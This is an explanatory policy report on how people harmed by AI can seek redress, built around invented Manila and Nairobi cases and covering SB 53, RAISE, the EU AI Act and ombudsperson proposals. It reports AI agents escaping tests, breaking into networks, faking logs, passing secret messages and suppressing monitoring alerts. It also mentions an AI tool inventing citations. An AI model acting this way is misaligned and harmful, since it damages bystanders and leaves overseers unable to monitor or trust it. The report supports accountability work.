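1. The complainant explains who she is, what the company did, which part of the guidelines it ignored and what she wants.
2. The office makes an initial assessment, usually after hearing from the company. It checks whether the issue is genuine and substantiated and whether the company has a connection to it.
3. If it accepts the case, it offers mediation or another form of assisted discussion.
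4. It publishes a statement on the agreement or on why the parties failed to reach one. It may add recommendations and check later whether the company followed them.

The whole process should take a little over a year, but it often takes longer. The office cannot force a company to attend, produce documents or pay, but some governments impose consequences on companies that refuse. Canada, for example, can withdraw its support for a company's business abroad.

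A British case about surveillance software shows these limits. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained that Gamma International had supplied spyware which Bahrain used against activists. Gamma disclosed little, and the UK office could not establish that the company had supplied Bahrain. In 2015 the office still publicly found that Gamma's human rights policies fell short of the guidelines and recommended changes, but the activists received no compensation.

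The US office, in the State Department, is weaker still because it offers mediation but does not decide whether a company has breached the guidelines. It has relied on a federal mediation service, which President Trump ordered cut to the legal minimum in March 2025. A court later blocked the cuts. Anyone planning to file should first ask whether the US office has staff and a mediator available. The office's known case closest to AI came from young Rohingya refugees, who complained about the role of Meta's algorithms in spreading hatred in Myanmar. The office was considering the case in 2022. It concerned the ranking of social media posts, not a general-purpose model.

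The German office is a more promising choice for the Nairobi applicant. She could ask it to mediate with the employer over how the screening tool treats gaps in employment, including for future applicants. A Contact Point can't help the Malaysian operator, whose dispute is with a government rather than a company.

### What the Manila clinic should do

The clinic should write to the developer first, sending the letter to the company's legal and security teams as well as through the public form. The letter should give the time of the break-in and the network addresses involved, attach copies of the clinic's logs, and demand that the company keep all records of the test. A US court can penalise a company that fails to preserve electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, and an early demand makes it harder for the company to claim that it had no warning.

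Reports to the FTC and California's attorney general take little effort and might help an investigation already under way. A complaint to the US Contact Point could lead to talks about compensation and better safeguards if the company agrees to take part, but only a court could order the company to pay.

The clinic's most obvious US claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Victims can sue under it for certain kinds of harm, including interference with a patient's treatment, and it covers computers abroad whose use affects US commerce or communications. However, the relevant offences require intentional or knowing conduct, and the Act rules out claims for negligent software design. The company would argue that it never meant the agent to leave the test. The clinic's case would be stronger if internal messages showed that staff saw the agent breaking into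 outside networks and let it continue.

Negligence is therefore the more natural claim, because the clinic would have to prove only that the company failed to take reasonable care. The clinic would argue that anyone who tests an agent with hacking abilities should keep it away from other people's networks. Under California law, people generally cannot recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, so the clinic would need to show that losing its records was damage to property. Courts have not settled how either claim applies to an AI agent that acts without instructions.

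The company would probably ask the court to send the case to the Philippines. The clinic could reply that the engineers and test records are in California and that the decision to run the test was made there. Even if the clinic lost this argument, it could benefit, because US judges commonly dismiss such cases only if the company agrees to appear in the foreign court. Without that agreement, a Philippine court might lack jurisdiction over a US company with no business in the country.

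The clinic could then use Section 1782, a US law that lets federal courts order people and companies in their district to provide evidence for a foreign case. The plaintiff does not have to be American, but the judge can refuse the request. If the clinic won in Manila, it could ask a California court to enforce the judgment. California generally recognises foreign judgments for compensation if the proceedings were fair and the foreign court had jurisdiction, but the same law does not cover fines imposed by foreign regulators.

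This could take years, and a small clinic may not find a lawyer willing to take the risk. The clinic's chances would improve if the agent had damaged other organisations too, because they could all share costs and compare logs.

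## Reporting an AI incident as an affected person

The Manila clinic could wait years for a judgment, but it could send an incident report this week. A complaint has to accuse someone of breaking a rule and go to an authority with power over them, whereas an incident report only has to describe what happened. Someone who reads several reports may notice that break-ins in three countries had the same cause, which none of the victims could tell from its own logs. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a number no single victim could have worked out.

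The person who reports benefits much less. She has no right to compensation or a decision, and often not even to a reply. A GDPR complaint at least obliges an authority to tell her the outcome, though the authority may never warn anyone else. The clinic can file a report and still sue, but the report should include only facts the clinic can prove, because the company's lawyers may quote it in court.

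### Who may report, and to whom

| Route | Who may report | What counts | Who reads it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers must; any member of the public may | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The office must review developers' reports, but not the public's |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
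| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The provider investigates; the authority takes appropriate measures within seven days |
| OECD incident monitor | Mainly nobody; software collects news stories | Harm from AI, and events that could plausibly lead to it | Anyone | Nothing |
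| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near harm in which an AI system allegedly played a part | Editors, then anyone | The editors decide whether to publish |

The clinic can therefore use California's channel and the AI Incident Database now, and New York's from January. Article 73 is for companies.

### California's public channel

SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies write their own safety rules and the state collects evidence to check them. The reporting portal is running, and its web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, invites members of the public as well as developers to submit confidential reports. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require members of the public to live in California or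 the United States, so a clinic in Manila, for example, may file a report.

The harder condition is what happened. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and somebody dies or suffers an injury as a result.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
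3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes "death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

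Lost records alone do not meet the third definition, but an injury to one patient could. If a nurse gave a patient the wrong drug because the file was gone, the clinic would have a good argument that loss of control had caused bodily injury. The clinic should find out whether any patient came to harm before writing the report. If nobody did, it has to rely on the fourth definition, which depends on how the agent treated its own developer, and the clinic cannot see that.

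The model must also be one that SB 53 covers, meaning it was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders often cannot check this figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition, and must consider how easily outsiders could verify that a model meets it.

The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. It has no deadline for reading or answering them. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list, so the clinic should tell Philippine regulators itself. From 2027 the office will publish yearly anonymised figures on the incidents it has reviewed, which will leave out the clinic's incident if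 the office never reviews its report. California still has to decide how the office will sort incoming information, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

A report from the public, such as one from a clinic, can still give the state reason to ask why the developer did not report the incident itself. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not. Whenever developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a way for ordinary people to contact them, so the clinic can write to the company directly.

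### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

The best-known AI incident of 2026 did not go through any of these channels at first. The public learned of it on 16 July from the victim, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, which announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had done it during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). After both announcements, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers and partners.

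A state official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing in California on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the fourth definition. Arnold and Llerena went through its parts in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although the public evidence was thin, and that the test was arguably not designed to elicit such deception. The hardest part to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, since almost any gain in a model's abilities raises that risk a little.

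Some of the missing evidence came out after Snow had spoken. In a late August report, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. According to California's later lawsuit, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Deception would be easier to argue today than it was in July. But as Arnold and Llerena point out, the reporting system is circular, because a company has to establish the troubling facts before it owes the state the report that would reveal them.

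The Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office has to read the reports, so its concern is fair. But the law requires little more than a date and a short description, so a lower threshold would add almost no work for companies. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in.

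Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from OpenAI or from people it gave access to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's own investigation found its training may have inadvertently rewarded some of the behaviour. METR and Redwood could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, which Hugging Face's customers would probably have wanted to know.

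Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena in the autumn.

Some of the organisations affected were outside the United States. Reuters connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly. A clinic abroad, for example, would depend heavily on such a notice, because its logs may record a break-in without identifying whose agent was responsible.

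### Why California sued

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He claims that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a whole community. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

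Hugging Face could have sued over its own losses, but these were apparently modest, and it was working with OpenAI on a fuller account of the incident. A private lawsuit would also have been a poor way to change how OpenAI tests its models. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, and they cannot collect civil penalties. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in a special way. The attorney general can demand documents before filing a case, whereas a company normally has to sue first. Even so, Attorney General Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

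California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Courts may count violations differently, but an order restricting how OpenAI tests its agents would affect the company much more.

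The suit would do little directly for foreign victims. California also asks for the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, but a foreign clinic that paid OpenAI nothing would have nothing to recover. The clinic might gain evidence for a negligence claim, because documents made public in the case could show what staff knew about escaping agents. Bonta has invited anyone with relevant information to contact his office. If the Manila clinic's intruder was an OpenAI agent, the clinic should send its report to his office too, since prosecutors with an open case have more reason to read it than the Office of Emergency Services does.

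### New York's channel from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. It too requires a channel for reports from the public, which the office running it "may review", according to IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher. The state has opened a portal, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes it as a place for large developers to register. Anyone who wants to file in January should first check whether it also has a form for the public.

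New York's RAISE Act favours the person reporting more than California's law does in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the clock starts once they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Fines for large developers can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The office can choose to pass reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that does not expressly exclude foreign ones, so it might be able to alert a regulator in Manila. It must also consider sending them to New York's attorney general, who announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

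The act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A model on general sale in the United States will usually qualify, but an unreleased model that a company tests only in California may not. The act gives nobody a right to sue over violations. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect on the same day and also requires independent audits.

### Reports by companies in Europe

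Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it finds a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten days if someone died and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

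The report goes to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred. The Manila incident happened outside the EU, and the system that broke into the clinic was probably not high-risk. The Nairobi applicant has a better chance, because the employer made its decision in Germany, and a tool that discriminates unlawfully may breach laws that protect fundamental rights. She cannot file under Article 73 herself. But once the rules for hiring tools start in December 2027, an employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authority. If she sent the employer a letter with evidence of discrimination, it would be harder for the employer to say that it had not noticed. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the doubts about when Article 86 applies to existing tools also arise here.

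Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits them to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news stories and incident databases, and to tell users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels. An affected person who cannot get a company to report an incident may still be able to bring it to the company's attention through the press or an incident database. The AI Office's complaint tools are for alleged breaches of the Act.

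### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database is an independent collection of published accounts of AI incidents. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, started it, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone in any country can submit an account, but they normally need to link to something already online. A clinic whose incident no journalist has covered could publish a statement on its own website and submit that. Editors check whether the account describes a new incident or adds to one already in the database, and the entry names the alleged developer, the deployer and those harmed.

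Researchers, journalists and lawyers can use the database to check whether something has happened before. It cannot make a company hand over its records, and its contents depend on what people publish. Harm from internal tests is especially likely to be missing. The number of entries about a company also depends as much on how closely the press follows it as on how dangerous its products are.

The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news from around the world. It shows trends well but is likely to miss an incident at a small clinic that no newspaper covered. In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, which lists 29 things an incident report may cover, including the kind of harm, its severity and who suffered it. Governments can adopt the framework as a template, but it does not set up an office to receive reports. A clinic can still use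 the framework's headings, which would make it easier for officials in different countries to compare its report with others.

### A sample report from Manila

SB 53 requires California's form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. In the invented case below, the company has emailed the clinic admitting that the agent was its own.

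> **Date of the incident:** 14 November 2026, from about 11 p.m. Manila time until we disconnected our network at 4 a.m. NOT KNOWN: whether the agent had entered earlier without our noticing. **Why it qualifies:** We believe the developer lost control of a frontier model. The developer's email of 20 November says the agent was not supposed to leave the test. We are checking whether any patient received the wrong treatment because of missing records, and will send the result by 11 December. NOT KNOWN: whether the agent deceived the developer or avoided its monitoring, and whether the model is large enough for the law to cover it. **What happened:** An AI agent entered our clinic's network without permission. We lost the records of about 2,300 patients and cancelled appointments for four days. We have never been a customer of the developer. NOT KNOWN: why the agent chose our network, whether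 it copied any records, and whether it entered other organisations. **Internal use of a model:** Yes, according to the developer's email, which describes an internal test. NOT KNOWN: which model the agent ran on, and whether the public can already use it. **Other information:** We have kept our logs and can provide them securely. We have notified the National Privacy Commission of the Philippines. Please confirm you have received this report and ask the developer for the facts marked NOT KNOWN.

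The developer could probably supply most of the missing facts from its test records. Whether the report qualifies may depend on two of them, the deception and the size of the model. The clinic should say what it does not know rather than guess, because the company could easily use a wrong guess to discredit the rest of the report. It should leave patients' names out of every version, and leave technical details that could help another intruder out of the published version.

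The requests at the end do not bind the office, but they are still worth making because an official who does read the report will know what to ask the company.

### Proposals for a wider system

Voluntary reporting has limits. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company said only that it aimed to share information with governments about certain severe risks. Most proposals for improvement would make companies tell governments more. Arnold and Llerena want governments to receive reports of unexpected behaviour and safety failures before anyone gets hurt, and more information about unreleased models. They also want investigators to have the power to obtain details, and governments to exchange what they learn. The EU AI Act already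 allows its authorities to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed suitable agreements.

These changes could help the clinic, but they would not give it a way to file a report itself. If the Philippines had such an agreement, its officials might learn that the same agent had entered a Spanish hospital's computer systems. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. A Philippine law could require these reports, but the country would need a way to press a US company to comply.

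Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in 2024 that the United States combine mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from citizens, with the last open to affected people. They argued that companies do not see, or do not mention, everything their products do. The drawback is that a public form attracts many duplicates and grievances that have little to do with AI, and somebody has to read them all. California has dealt with this by letting the office that receives the reports choose whether to read them, which limits its workload but gives people little reason to submit one.

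*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) makes a different proposal, which would let outsiders report flaws in general-purpose AI even if no harm has occurred yet. It calls for a standard form for flaw reports, company programmes that accept them and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, and a central body that passes each report to everyone it concerns. The central body would help because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. It could also keep a dangerous flaw confidential until developers have had time to fix it.

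This would suit a researcher, or a user who can show that a chatbot repeatedly makes false accusations against people. It would suit the clinic less well, because the clinic cannot reproduce the agent's behaviour. The clinic's report would be much more useful if the central body could match it with a flaw a researcher had found in the same model.

Submissions to the UN's 2026 Global Dialogue on AI Governance also included ideas for international incident reporting, but these were advice to governments, and an affected person cannot use the Dialogue to report an incident. The simplest improvement may not need a new world body. National regulators could accept reports from their own residents in the OECD's format and forward them to the developer's home authority. The Manila clinic could then file at home, and an official in California would find it harder to ignore a letter from another government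 than one from a clinic.

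## Proposals for AI ombudspersons

No one is required to tell the Manila clinic what happened to its incident report. An ombudsperson would have to reply, and could read records that the clinic will never see. Researchers, campaigners and politicians in several countries have proposed such an office for AI, but most proposals are only a few lines long. The existing European Ombudsman is a better guide to how one would work. It investigates complaints about the EU's institutions and has begun to look into how they deal with AI.

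### How an ombudsperson handles a complaint

The Ombudsman's powers come from the European Parliament's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2021/1163* (2021), and the European Ombudsman's *How we work* describes how a case usually proceeds. Suppose a hospital in Spain wrote to the AI Office a year ago about an AI agent that broke into its network, and has had no reply.

1. The hospital complains to the Ombudsman. It must first have tried to settle the matter with the AI Office, and it has two years from the day it learned the facts.
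2. The Ombudsman's staff check that the complaint meets these conditions and that there are grounds for an inquiry. If so, they question the European Commission, which the AI Office belongs to, and may inspect its files.
3. If the problem is easy to fix, the Ombudsman proposes a solution. The case normally ends there if the Commission accepts.
4. If the Commission refuses and the Ombudsman finds maladministration, she can make recommendations. The Commission has three months to respond in detail and can ask for two more.
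5. The Ombudsman closes the case with a decision on whether the Commission acted properly. She can report a serious case to the European Parliament.

Maladministration means poor administration, such as a long delay or a refusal without proper reasons. In one case, the Commission opened proceedings against Spain over airport noise in 2016, and the Ombudsman found a three-year period with no trace of action. The hospital could make the same kind of complaint about the AI Office. But the Ombudsman could not order the Commission to fine a developer, or order anyone to pay the hospital. Complaining to her also does not extend the deadline for going to court.

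Of an ombudsman's powers, access to documents is the hardest for a complainant to replace. EU institutions must give the Ombudsman any information she requests for an inquiry, and officials must answer her questions. She can see classified files if she needs them, but she normally has to read them on the institution's premises, and any outside party that supplied the material must first agree. She may not pass confidential documents to the complainant without permission. The hospital might therefore learn that the Commission had good reasons for doing nothing, without learning what the developer had told the Commission.

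### Why institutions usually comply

EU institutions accepted 89% of the solutions and 78% of the suggestions for improvement that the Ombudsman made in cases closed in 2024, according to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*. The overall rate was 72%, which also includes formal recommendations, so institutions must have accepted those less often. This is to be expected, because recommendations usually follow a failed attempt at a friendly solution.

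Many of the Ombudsman's requests cost institutions little to meet. In May 2025, a subcontractor on an EU programme in Latin America complained that he was still waiting to be paid. After the Ombudsman intervened, the Commission apologised and paid him with interest. Institutions also know that she may return to a subject. In 2016, her office examined the Commission's contacts with tobacco lobbyists, and it was still monitoring them in 2025.

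The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman and receives her yearly assessment of who has complied. If an institution rejects a recommendation, she can send Parliament a special report, and Parliament must then take appropriate action, according to the European Union's *European Ombudsman*. Frontex, the EU's border agency, once rejected a recommendation to set up a complaints mechanism, arguing that member states were responsible for individual incidents. Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, took the dispute to Parliament, as EU Reporter described. Frontex had a mechanism from 2016. By January 2021 it had dealt with only 22 admissible complaints, none of them about Frontex's own staff, according to EU Reporter's *Ombudsman makes suggestions to improve accountability of Frontex's work*.

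Institutions are least likely to comply when they believe they have something important to protect. A journalist asked the Commission for the social media platform X's assessment of its own risks. The Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests and an ongoing investigation. The Ombudsman found maladministration and recommended that the Commission examine the document properly, but closed the case without success in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. People who ask for AI developers' safety documents will probably meet the same arguments.

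Some ombudspersons have stronger powers. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can order a bank or insurer to compensate a customer, as the consumer organisation Which? explains. A complainant can therefore infer very little about an office's powers from the title "ombudsperson", and anyone drafting a proposal has to decide which powers the office should have.

### National proposals

The best-known proposal is in a 2022 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, *Artificial intelligence's redress problem* (Ogunleye, 2023). It describes an AI ombudsperson who would settle disputes independently and keep a public record of AI incidents. Companies would also have internal ombudspersons. *Redress and Remedy*, by the Egyptian digital rights group Masaar, recommends much the same.

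In its *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper* (2023), CHOICE, Australia's largest consumer group, argued that people often cannot tell whether a harm involves privacy, human rights or consumer law. It proposed a digital ombudsperson who would take the complaint anyway and refer it elsewhere if necessary. This is a good argument, and it is even stronger for foreigners, who are less likely to know which authority does what. CHOICE also wanted a separate AI Commissioner to enforce the law, so that the ombudsperson could concentrate on individual disputes.

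In Canada, Badri Narayanan has proposed an AI Ombudsperson Office, along with clearer liability laws and a national platform for incident reports. In March 2026 Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament, asked the digital ministry to create a federal AI ombudsperson, according to the news site www1.ru. South Africa's government included an AI Ombudsperson in its 2026 draft AI policy. A bill in New York City would set up an office with some of the same functions but a different title, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026).

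| Proposal | Who could complain | Against whom | Powers | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley white paper, 2022 | Individuals and communities with a grievance about AI | Developers and deployers | Investigate and resolve disputes; keep a public record of incidents | Ogunleye does not mention them |
| CHOICE, Australia, 2023 | Consumers harmed online, including by AI | Not specified, but mainly businesses | Decide complaints; refer them to other bodies | The aim is to protect consumers in Australia |
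| Badri Narayanan, Canada | People harmed by an AI system | Not specified; examples include lenders, employers and immigration authorities | Investigate | Not mentioned, although immigration is an example |
| Masaar, Egypt | People harmed by AI | Mainly companies | Investigate and resolve complaints | Not mentioned |
| Chernyshov, Russia, 2026 | Individuals and organisations | Whoever made a decision using AI | Help settle disputes before trial; advise government bodies | The stated purpose is to protect citizens |
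| Draft policy, South Africa, 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; a separate fund would pay compensation | The fund was for citizens |
| City council bill, New York, 2026 | People who allege that a use of AI broke consumer law | Businesses under the city's consumer protection laws | Review and answer complaints; recommend enforcement | Not mentioned |

No government appears to have adopted any of these proposals. The New York bill was still in committee in June 2026. South Africa came closest when its Cabinet approved the draft policy in March. News24 then found that the document cited nonexistent academic articles. At least six of its 67 sources were invented, probably by an AI tool, according to Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026). The minister announced in April that he was withdrawing the policy and did so formally in June, ITWeb reported. He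 withdrew it because of the citations, not the ombudsperson proposal, so the proposal could return in a new draft.

South Africa's draft would have combined an ombudsperson with a compensation fund modelled on the country's Road Accident Fund, which pays people injured on the roads. This combination is worth keeping because an ombudsperson who could only recommend payment could at least refer claimants to the fund. However, the draft did not extend the fund to foreigners.

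It is less clear that an ombudsperson should also keep a public record of incidents. A record would help the office notice when many people complain about the same tool. But companies settle disputes more readily if they can admit a mistake in private, and they may become less frank if the same office publishes what it learns. The office could publish anonymised accounts after each case closes, though these would tell the public less.

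A larger gap in the proposals is that they do not ensure people can complain to an ombudsperson in another country. A Kenyan AI ombudsperson would have to accept the Nairobi applicant's complaint but, like Kenya's Data Commissioner, could not force a German employer to open its files. A Philippine ombudsperson would face the same limit with the Manila clinic's complaint. Both complainants need an ombudsperson in the country where the decision was made who accepts complaints from abroad. A single sentence in the founding law would be enough: "Anyone, wherever they live, may complain about an AI system that an organisation develops, tests or uses in this country." The word "tests" would allow the clinic to complain.

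### What existing offices do about AI

Some existing ombudspersons already work on AI. According to the European Ombudsman, national offices in Europe have examined significant errors and bias in public bodies' algorithms, and whether officials can explain and oversee the results. In Canada, the Alberta Ombudsman chairs a new committee on AI for the country's parliamentary ombudspersons. These offices mostly deal with public authorities, so they can help someone flagged by a benefits algorithm but not someone rejected by a private employer.

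The EU AI Act can extend ombudspersons' powers a little. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to keep about high-risk systems. While the law was still a draft, the European Ombudsman's *Closing note on the Strategic Initiative concerning the impact of artificial intelligence* pointed out that member states could give ombudspersons this role. Ireland's Ombudsman for Children, who investigates complaints about public bodies, schools and some hospitals, asked in *OCO Submission Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for Article 77 bodies to receive more money for their new powers. Much of the documentation is not required until December 2027, so these bodies have some time to prepare.

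The European Ombudsman can examine the conduct of the AI Office. In early 2026 she opened an inquiry into the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. A member of the European Parliament had complained that the code allowed developers not to report some of the energy their models consume, although the AI Act requires them to. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Ombudsman asks the Commission to justify that view.

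Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups had complained about the same code in June 2025, alleging that consultancies the Commission hired to help draft it had conflicts of interest. The Ombudsman has also asked how the Commission supervises the private bodies that write technical standards for the Act, after a civil-society organisation objected that these bodies need not disclose who works on the standards and do not publish the minutes of their meetings. Companies that follow the standards can generally presume that they comply with the law, which gives the people who write them real influence.

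She also deals with the EU's own use of AI. One inquiry began when a Polish company failed to win EU funding and alleged that outside experts had used AI tools to assess its proposal, according to CADE's *European Ombudsman opens inquiry into AI use in EU funding evaluations*. That complaint is more like the Nairobi applicant's than the others are, because the company lost a competition and suspects that AI helped to judge it.

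In all these cases the Ombudsman examines EU officials and cannot investigate OpenAI, a German employer or the US government. She also cannot review political decisions or the merits of legislation, so she could criticise the AI Office for ignoring a letter but not the EU for leaving the clinic's case out of the AI Act.

### Who may complain to the European Ombudsman

Article 2 of the European Ombudsman's statute allows complaints from any EU citizen and from any person or organisation living or registered in a member state. The complainant does not have to be the person harmed. A Kenyan student living in Munich can complain, and so can a German citizen in Nairobi, but non-EU citizens living outside the EU and organisations registered outside it cannot.

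Foreigners can still write to the European Ombudsman. According to her complaint form, she "cannot normally deal with" complaints from people outside the eligible groups, but she may open an inquiry on her own initiative into the issue they raise. Such an inquiry follows the standard procedure, though nobody outside the EU has a right to have a complaint considered for admission.

People affected by the European Investment Bank, which lends for projects around the world, once had a firmer promise. A text from the bank shows that the Ombudsman undertook, in a 2008 agreement with it, to open an inquiry whenever the complainant's foreign status was the only obstacle. The agreement ended in 2023, but the European Ombudsman's *Memorandum of understanding with EIB* gives an assurance that the office will continue to look into complaints from non-EU complainants where there are grounds to do so.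 A similar public commitment for the AI Office would require little, because it would only bind the Ombudsman to use a power she already has.

A recent case about the bank shows what people abroad can gain. The bank had refused to release its environmental and social assessment of a project in Nairobi. After an inquiry, it agreed to publish such assessments before its board decides on funding, for projects outside the EU that are likely to affect the environment significantly. People who live near a planned project can now object before that decision.

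The Ombudsman has been less helpful on foreigners' requests for documents. In 2021 she accepted Frontex's restrictions on requests from non-EU citizens, according to Statewatch's *Ombudsman fails non-EU citizens in Frontex access to documents decision*. A foreigner who needs EU documents may therefore do better to ask someone in the EU to request them.

The same solution works for complaints. Privacy International and other groups, including the Paris-based International Federation for Human Rights, obtained inquiries into EU support for surveillance outside the EU. If the AI Office ignores the Manila clinic, the clinic should look for a European patients' or digital rights organisation that will write to the office and then complain to the Ombudsman in its own name. The clinic should also send its own complaint, since the Ombudsman may take it up.

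The Nairobi applicant needs to complain to a different body, because her grievance is with German authorities. Germany has no national ombudsperson, but the petitions committees of its parliaments do similar work, and its constitution gives everyone, not only Germans, the right to petition. If a state's data protection authority neglects her complaint, she can petition that state's parliament as well as go to court.

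### What the United Nations has proposed

A UN ombudsperson could avoid the problem of residence, but *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, did not recommend one. The report did describe accountability as "often notable for its absence", and found that 118 countries had no part in any of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN.

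The UN report "Governing AI for Humanity" recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these would hear complaints from individuals. Governments could voluntarily use the dialogue to share incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies, but the Philippine government, for example, could hardly raise the loss of one clinic's records there.

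The UN General Assembly has since set up the dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants raised the subject of remedies. Five civil-society coalitions complained afterwards that people often have no clear way to challenge decisions made with AI, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted national laws to put an accountable person in charge of such decisions and to set reasonable time limits, so that people can obtain a remedy. They also urged the next session, due in New York in May 2027, to discuss the right to a remedy, but their recommendations on human rights did not include an international complaints body. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* does not list one among the official summary's main themes either.

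None of these documents contains a detailed design for a frontier AI ombudsperson. The UN has an ombudsperson for people on one of its sanctions lists, and the United States once had one for European complaints about surveillance. But a frontier AI ombudsperson would have to investigate companies as well as officials, which makes the role harder to design.

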